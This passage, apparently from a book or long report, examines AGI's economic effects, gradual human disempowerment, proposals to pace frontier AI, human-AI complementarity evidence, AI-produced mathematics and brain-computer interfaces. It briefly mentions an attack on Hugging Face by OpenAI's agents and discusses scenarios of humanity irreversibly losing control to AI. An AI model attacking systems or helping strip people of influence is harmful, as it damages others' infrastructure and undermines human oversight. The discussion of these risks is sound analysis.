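Trade also takes effort. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. Some argue that AGI and people could still trade usefully, because even a highly capable AGI has other things to do with its time. People nevertheless trade very little with ants, partly because they cannot explain to an ant what they want. People can at least understand instructions, but if explaining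 a task to the inspector and checking the result takes more than three minutes of AI time, the AI system does better without the inspector.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) models the long run on the assumption that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from *supplementary* work, which need not increase for growth to continue. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because the computing power that could replace them is more useful elsewhere. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Restrepo suggests that much of today's work "may never be automated" for this reason.

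Wages in the model approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which corresponds to the three minutes of AI time in the example. Labour's share of total income approaches zero, but wages need not. Once the bottlenecks are automated, output is the sum of what people and computers contribute. Suppose people contribute 60 and computers 40. If computing power grows tenfold and everything else stays the same, people still contribute 60, but computers contribute 400, and labour's share falls from 60% to 13%. After a hundredfold increase, labour's share is 1.5% and the economy is about forty times as large as at the start, but workers earn the same as before.

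Whether people are well off then depends mostly on who owns the computers, or on how governments tax and distribute the income. The model also does not predict a singularity. Even when AGI does all the bottleneck work in science, the rate of technological progress depends on how fast computing power grows, so growth can stay exponential without becoming infinite.

Restrepo's result fits the formula for speed because the economy automates the work that would otherwise slow everything else down, and people keep the rest. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, summarise his answer as AGI decoupling economic growth from human labour. In such an economy, a person can have a job for life without their work affecting growth.

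### Work without influence

Dockworkers can close a port by striking, so their employers have to negotiate. If AI could do inspectors' work for 50 cents an hour, a strike by the inspectors would cost their employer only 50 cents an hour for each of them. Comparative advantage may preserve their jobs, but it gives them almost no bargaining power. Shareholders, by contrast, can influence a company without doing any of its work.

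Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this concern to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions have served people partly because they depended on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a practical reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or anyone intending it. It may be sensible for a company to replace a department with AI, or for a ministry to let AI assess benefit claims, but each of these decisions leaves people with a little less influence.

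The changes can also reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money through AI can lobby for laws that favour it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, in which humanity irreversibly loses its ability to shape its future, even without any sudden advance in AI. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a singularity, though faster progress would leave less time to respond.

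Pensioners no longer work, yet in many democracies they have considerable political influence because they vote, own property and have legal rights. Such rights might protect everybody if AI made human work unnecessary. But today's pensioners live in states that still depend on younger workers. Oil states are a closer comparison, since a government funded by oil needs little from its citizens, and many such governments are unresponsive to them. Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, remained a democracy. This suggests that people can keep their influence without being economically necessary if they secure it beforehand, although no country has yet had to do so when machines could also replace its officials and soldiers.

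*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is open to question. People who lose pay and influence gradually still have some of both and can use them to resist, as some Americans did when they blocked data centres in early 2026. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider the outcome inevitable either, and call for international coordination, regulation and research on how to strengthen human influence. Still, resistance is harder to organise when each step is small and brings some benefit, such as a cheaper service.

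### Slowing down to keep people involved

A company that chooses to keep people in the process risks losing to competitors that don't. Most proposals to keep people involved therefore try to bind every company at once.

Anthropic's chief executive set out such a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that safety work could not keep up. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, even an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the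 risk and would give society time to debate how to use the technology.

Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, common standards and limits among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the essay, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

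Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The main instrument is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

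Such a rule would cap the number of rounds the feedback loop could complete in a year. Without one, rounds that start at six months and keep halving in length would all fit into a year, however many there were. If every new model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. Growth would then be exponential at most, as long as each round brought a similar percentage improvement. If each round doubled the quality of the software, a year would bring a 64-fold improvement with the 60-day wait and a 16-fold improvement with the 90-day wait. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26 rounds, or an improvement of about 67 million times, so this wait would hardly matter in a very fast loop because other limits would apply first.

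Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones. The waiting period works more like the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's first reactor slow, because it lengthens each round of improvement without making it less productive. A company could partly get around it by making bigger improvements in each round, or by letting older models continue the research during the wait.

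The ninety-day wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build another. This would keep them involved by rule, as Weston and Foerster's vision seems to require. But slower progress does not by itself keep people involved. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A laboratory with no human researchers could meet that definition if it worked slowly enough. And if people rely on other AI systems to study the new model, the ninety days may pass without anyone understanding it.

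Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, objected to the direction of the industry more than to its speed. "We should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI," he wrote on 22 November, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He believes that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacks only specialised know-how, practical infrastructure and experiments. His main example was that a mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he considers AI research much less demanding than that proof and expects AI to automate it soon. But the mathematician found the proof together with Claude, so it is weak evidence that AI can do research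 without people.

Wang rejects the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. He wants technology that gives everyone more agency, and thinks this will probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". He is less clear about what it should do instead, but he endorses Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve AI. That would leave fewer resources for the feedback loop, but it would not give people a role in it. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang does not say whether Meta itself is on the default path.

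Some opponents of a slowdown doubt that there is anything to slow down. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told his followers that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no cause for concern. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an economic version of this view by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If they are right, people will remain useful in AI research for longer, and a waiting period would prevent less. It would still delay some benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. By his estimate,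 a delay of a year or two could lead to many deaths, but he considers the risk of going too fast more serious.

Others suspect his motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that his proposed rules would depend on evaluators with close ties to Anthropic, which had just sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies to write the rules in their own favour. Self-interest does not make a proposal wrong, but Le Pogam has identified a gap. A waiting period gives regulators and a few thousand employees more time to decide, but most people gain no influence unless legislatures use the time for the public debate that Amodei wants.

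The most difficult objection is international competition. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he rejects a full pause and wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. But the third step of his plan needs China's cooperation, and those restrictions make it harder to get. The two countries face the same problem as competing companies, except that no government has authority over both to enforce a rule.

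Some critics think the plan does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that after Wang's post, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but doubts that audits and risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. He also finds that AI companies have not given the embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

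## What people and AI achieve together as the AI improves

A law or a waiting period can keep people in AI research, but it cannot make them useful there. AI helps a person if the two do better together than the person would alone, but the person improves the result only if the two also do better than the AI would alone.

Suppose a radiologist has to decide for each of 100 X-rays whether a bone is broken. Alone, she gets 70 right, while an AI system gets 90 right. Now she sees the AI's answer before giving her own. She corrects five of its ten mistakes, but she also wrongly overrules nine of its 90 correct answers. Together they get 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right. That is 16 more than she gets alone, but the hospital would get four more right by using the AI alone.

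The table shows what happens if the AI improves but her judgement does not, so that she always catches half of its mistakes and wrongly changes a tenth of its correct answers.

| AI alone | Mistakes she catches | Correct answers she spoils | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| 70 | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |
| 98 | 1 | 9.8 | 89.2 |

In every row she does better with the AI than the 70 she gets alone, but the pair beats the AI only when the AI gets fewer than about 83 right. A better AI makes fewer mistakes for her to catch and gives more correct answers for her to wrongly change. She could avoid lowering its score by trusting it more, if she knew how good it was. She could also learn to recognise its mistakes more reliably. If she wrongly changed only one correct answer in a hundred, the pair would stay ahead until the AI got about 98 right.

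A person and an AI can do better together than either could alone only if each supplies something the other lacks, which is called complementarity. The example shows that the person must also know when her own contribution is better than the AI's.

### From freestyle chess to controlled experiments

Vinge suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and within a few years such teams were competing. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers did much of the calculation at which Kasparov was superior.

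Freestyle tournaments later allowed any combination of people and machines. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a well-known tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their method, since they knew which program to consult in each position and how to make it search deeper. He also reported that a strong player with a weak laptop could beat Hydra, a machine built for chess. People could therefore still improve on a machine's play eight years after Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, the best human player.

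Teams of people and chess programs lost their advantage over programs alone as the programs improved. A person who overrules a chess program is now usually wrong. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every top-level game ends in a draw, so a skilled human partner has little chance to improve the result. But chess leaves unusually little for people to contribute because its rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas in most work somebody still has to decide what the aim is.

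*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern across many kinds of task. It combined 370 effect sizes from more than 100 recent experiments, using a method fixed in advance. The effect size used, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically spread by 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

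People with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). By this second comparison, the combination gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better, as the radiologist's table would suggest.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images or predict outcomes. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. Almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis, and AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The agents selected 420 papers, with 1,955 effect sizes, from 15,495 records. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone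 or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. When a person and an AI system are equally good, one will still score higher by luck, and the combination is compared with that higher score. With 50 results for each, this bias lowers g by at most about 0.08, so it cannot explain the loss.

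AI helped people most on tasks where the AI alone outperformed them. A study that reports a large benefit to workers may therefore be describing a task that the AI should do without them. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of the literature does not show whether the AI would do better without people.

More encouragingly, combinations did better by both comparisons when people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this finding is exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. The radiologist and the AI answer the same question, and she has to decide which answer to believe. If they divided the work, so that she examined the patient while the AI read the X-ray, she would have information that it lacked.

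The averages may not apply well to today's best systems. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments will have used models that developers have since replaced. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Nearly all the variation between experiments reflects real differences between them, so some combinations probably did beat both the person and the AI working alone. An hour-long experiment also gives people little time to learn when a system is reliable, which the amateurs of 2005 had evidently learned.

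### More code than software

Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, and they have had years to learn how. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

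METR updated this finding in February 2026, after a second trial with more developers. Those who had taken part before now needed about 18% less time with AI, and new participants about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. AI probably slowed this group down in early 2025 and sped it up within a year, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

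Both trials test only whether AI helps a developer. They also measure time per task, whereas users care about working software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with releases and downloads in a study that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

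One likely reason is that somebody has to read the code before it goes out. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and has time to review thirteen. With AI it writes 28, but it can still release only thirteen, 30% more than before. Review has replaced writing as the limit, so making the AI write even faster wouldn't increase releases. Review is the human share of the work in the formula for speed, and people had hardly noticed it as a limit while reviewers had time to spare.

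Other explanations would also fit the study's figures. When code takes less work to write, people are tempted to start projects that are not worth finishing, and some of the extra activity may be corrections of the AI's own mistakes. The missing downloads suggest that demand matters too, since people won't download even a perfectly reviewed program unless they want it. If a company let AI do the reviewing, the queue would disappear, but whether the software got better or worse would depend on the same comparison as in the radiologist's case.

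### Who leads the research

Anthropic tries to measure how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, using an R&D Automation Index that sorts the work into levels. At the level called AL4, Claude leads a piece of work and people supervise. Less than 1% of the work was at this level in February 2026, and by August the share was 26%.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. A model that exaggerates Claude's part would inflate the level of the index, but not the rise if it exaggerated equally in both months. More seriously, the index measures who does the work, not how good the result is. A manager can hand over a quarter of the projects because the AI does them better, or because it does them almost as well at a fraction of the cost. METR found that AI still speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, which suggests that the remaining three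 quarters include much of the important work.

OpenAI's figures from September give some idea of what supervision involves. The company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that over half of successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Some of those tasks might have succeeded without help, only later, and an intervention can be anything from answering a question to rescuing the project. Still, this is better evidence of complementarity than most experiments provide, because it concerns what the AI could not finish alone.

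AI agents may lack judgement more than technique. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model ended much the same way.

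The verdict of the people who had already answered these questions fits the other evidence, although two cases are very few and such people may be hard to please with a different answer. In open-ended research, there is no test for whether an agent has found something worth knowing, so a person has to decide. Mathematics is different in one respect, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. If AI can do research without people in any field, it should be able to do so in mathematics.

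### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Most of them came from one fixed procedure, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

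*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the claims. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%, which makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it attempted. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, counting them raises the computing time for each of the 372 results from three hours to about 32. Even so, Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results to be of the highest theoretical interest, and some mathematicians have spent whole careers without solving one such problem.

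As far as outsiders can tell, people did little of the mathematics in most of these results. They built the model, ran the procedure and, for a paper on the Riemann zeta function, edited the text to make it readable. They may not have chosen all the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the problems itself. These problems were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this.

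OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error was in one manuscript, but it also ruined a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the repairs, which ranged from corrected claims to an outdated citation. Leech and colleagues note that repairs of this kind are common in frontier mathematics. The number of manuscripts that need checking at once is new. If a careful review takes an expert two weeks, all 722 would keep one expert busy for almost 28 years.

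About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of them to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems on which the model failed, because without them nobody outside OpenAI can judge where the model needs help.

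Readers have made slow progress. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and noted that Lean had verified only one. By late November, little had changed since October. Experts accepted some impressive results, three manuscripts had been withdrawn, and few people had read the many others. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of the texts, he would probably have deleted them.

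### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, it places all of them on a single line in the complex plane, those with real part 1/2. Their position determines how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and it is wrong by only 38,262. The mathematician Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to x is always less than

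√x · ln(x) / (8π)

for all but small values of x. At a trillion, that is about 1.1 million.

Two AI results came close to the problem before anyone solved it. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line. People contributed almost no mathematics to this attempt. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while staff offered encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians examined the findings after Claude recommended that a number theorist validate them.

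In October, one of OpenAI's manuscripts proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Until then, nobody had been able to exclude even a narrow strip of fixed width. The result limits the error in estimates of the number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). When x is a trillion, that is about 32 billion, almost as many as there are primes below a trillion. The limit is far more informative for much larger numbers, but it is still much weaker than the one the Riemann hypothesis would give.

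Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic and one of the two people who had examined the August result, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) contains the longest published extracts from his note. He wrote that he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student and steered the work towards the right setting. Claude then supplied the step he expects to astonish mathematicians, a very long chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain replaces an ingredient of a classic proof for a related problem, because that ingredient is hard to find for the ordinary whole numbers. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November.

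Claude failed alone in August and succeeded with a specialist, Alpöge, in November, but this doesn't show that he made the difference. Anthropic may have used a better version of Claude in November, and it certainly had more experience with the problem. Measuring Alpöge's contribution would require giving the same system the same amount of time without him. His is also the only account of who did what, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, a coincidence he called "horrible" while rejecting the cynical reading of it.

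No one yet knows what people could have done without AI, either. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which he had shown to other mathematicians months before, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, a person working without AI would have reached the same goal at about the same time, though the AI-assisted proof took weeks, according to Alpöge's timeline.

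The case better illustrates how badly experts can judge the pace of progress. In August the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw no way for the approaches then in use to settle the hypothesis itself. He may well have been right, because Alpöge's proof took a different route. But Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave only a 10% chance that another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems would be solved by the end of the year.

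Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper because a printed version would have run to more than 250,000 pages by his count, a figure for which he later apologised as a joke. Either way, the proof is too long for anyone to check by reading, but volunteers certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" that it is correct. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a proof of a more general version.

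By December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award him its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, explained that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The theorem's truth is no longer at issue, but the institute has to decide whom, if anyone, to reward for a proof whose named author says his partner did the decisive part.

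### What a checked proof leaves for people to do

Lean reduces a proof to steps so small that a short program, the kernel, can test each one against the basic rules of logic. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows fixed rules, so how persuasive an argument sounds has no effect on it. This eases the reasonable worry about one computer marking another's homework, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts it. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

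None of this helps if the theorem in the code is not the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody writes it in Lean with a careless definition that counts every odd number as prime, the proof is trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, such as 100 = 1 + 99. Lean would accept this proof, so a person has to notice that the definition is wrong.

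For the Riemann hypothesis, people had already done this work. The statement was part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where number theorists had examined it closely. The volunteers put this statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people also compiled the whole library themselves and got the same result. Their confidence in 17 million unread lines therefore depends on a short statement that people had checked.

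Other results of 2026 lacked this protection. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and is also on the Clay Institute's list. The proof came with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed in October that the code does not match the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof that readers have been studying is not the one Lean checked.

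In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Clay problem. OpenAI left its 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves much less than OpenAI advertised. The official description of the problem excludes arguments that show some limit exists without establishing certain properties of that limit. Woit finds that OpenAI's proof doesn't establish those properties. He is a fierce critic of the company's publicity, and his charge of dishonesty goes beyond the mathematics. But no proof checker could have raised his mathematical objection, because it concerns what the problem requires.

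Translating ordinary proofs into code that a computer can check used to take specialists years, and AI is taking over that work too. In early September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had translated a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. By November, the company said the same task took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. AI is now clearly better than people at this kind of checking, which mathematicians had long done for one another. Mathematicians can stop checking each line for gaps and concentrate on whether the statement means what its author says it means.

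People can get a proof from AI more easily than they can understand it. Sutherland, who verified Alpöge's code on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians will need years to work out how to apply the proof. Maynard was excited that the problem was solved but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. That seems to include Alpöge, who has said that Claude's advances went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

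Dongryul Kim, a young number theorist in London, found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs applied directly to his research. The proof simplified his work, but he told the Financial Times, as relayed by Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), that he still didn't know whether anyone understood it. His supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, considers the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, but she insists that mathematicians need to know why an answer is right. The Oxford mathematician Marcus du Sautoy is more positive. AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he thinks he would otherwise have died without knowing the answer.

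AI systems do not have to wait for people to understand a result before building on it, so whether people's understanding limits further progress depends on who makes the next discovery. Four papers in OpenAI's release already cite another paper's result on the zeta function, and one on a famous problem of David Hilbert's depends on two other new and unconfirmed results from the same release. The sign error that spread from one manuscript to two more shows the risk of building on unconfirmed results, but formal checking would remove most of that risk. Mathematics could then advance much faster than mathematicians' understanding of it, at least in producing true theorems. This would be a small singularity in Vinge's sense, confined to one subject, because people could verify each result but not follow the field as a whole.

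Mathematicians disagree about whether to work with OpenAI. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a display of power, not scholarship, and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. More than 8,000 mathematicians had already signed a protest against OpenAI's hasty Navier–Stokes announcement. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who were also working on that problem, accused the company of using their data and ideas, which it denies. Yet they had relied heavily on several language models, including OpenAI's, to extend ideas of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

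OpenAI has promised to fund workshops for people to study what its models have found. AI may also help explain these findings. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups had set AI agents to work out a readable account of the proof that the committee was still withholding. An agent can write such an account in an afternoon, but a mathematician may need months to learn the proof's ideas well enough to use them.

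## Whether people can merge with machines

Mathematicians have begun to fall behind AI, but Ray Kurzweil thinks people will not have to, because they will merge with it instead of competing with it. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that AI "did not come from Mars" and regards it as one more way for people to expand how they think. He is not a neutral observer, because he advises Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces (BCIs). These devices pass signals between a brain and a computer without using muscles.

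Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines in stages, and he believes this has begun because people already use phones and computers to help them remember and calculate. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, he expects that by about 2030 the traces people leave online will be used to make convincing digital copies of them. In the 2030s, brain-computer interfaces would bring artificial components into people's decisions. Nanobots, machines small enough to enter the brain through its capillaries, would then link the cortex to computers and multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

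Elon Musk and Sam Altman have more defensive reasons for merging. Musk founded the BCI company Neuralink in 2016. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to make people "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through fingers is too slow. Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that merging was people's best chance of surviving superintelligence. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes his alternative, in which humanity serves as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fades away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software.) Altman thought a merge might begin with close friendship with a chatbot. In its extreme form, people would upload their brains.

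A merger that lets people keep up with AI would require a device that can read signals from a great many neurons, write signals back to them, and work safely for decades. The device would also have to improve thinking itself, because sending messages faster doesn't change a person's thoughts. Vinge proposed direct links to the brain but expected them to take much longer than better screens and networks.

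### Reading from the brain

When paralysed people try to move a hand, neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement still fire in patterns that depend on the intended movement. A brain-computer interface (BCI) records these patterns through electrodes, and software learns to translate them into commands. Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and has 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, which a robot inserts into the brain.

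Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by 25 November. That day, it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a "pivotal" trial. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test safety and usefulness in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. No health authority had approved a Neuralink device for general use by the end of October, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own figures.

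Those figures include speeds in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so someone who transmits 10 bits in a second has picked one of 1,024 options. Several participants moved a cursor as fast as able-bodied people do with a mouse, and one exceeded 10 bits per second in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words per minute, the speed of conversation, in a trial that turns brain signals into speech.

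The academic BrainGate trial tested typing with two participants, who used the system at home. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) gives a top speed of 22 words per minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. Calibrating the device took as few as 30 sentences. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that the faster typist could still speak. Dictation would probably have been quicker for that person. The other participant could not speak, and even a lower speed is extremely valuable to someone in that position.

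| Device | Task | Reported speed | People without paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Moving a cursor | Over 10 bits per second | 8–10 with a mouse |
| Neuralink | Typing | 40 words per minute | 120 |
| BrainGate | Typing | 22 words per minute | 120 |
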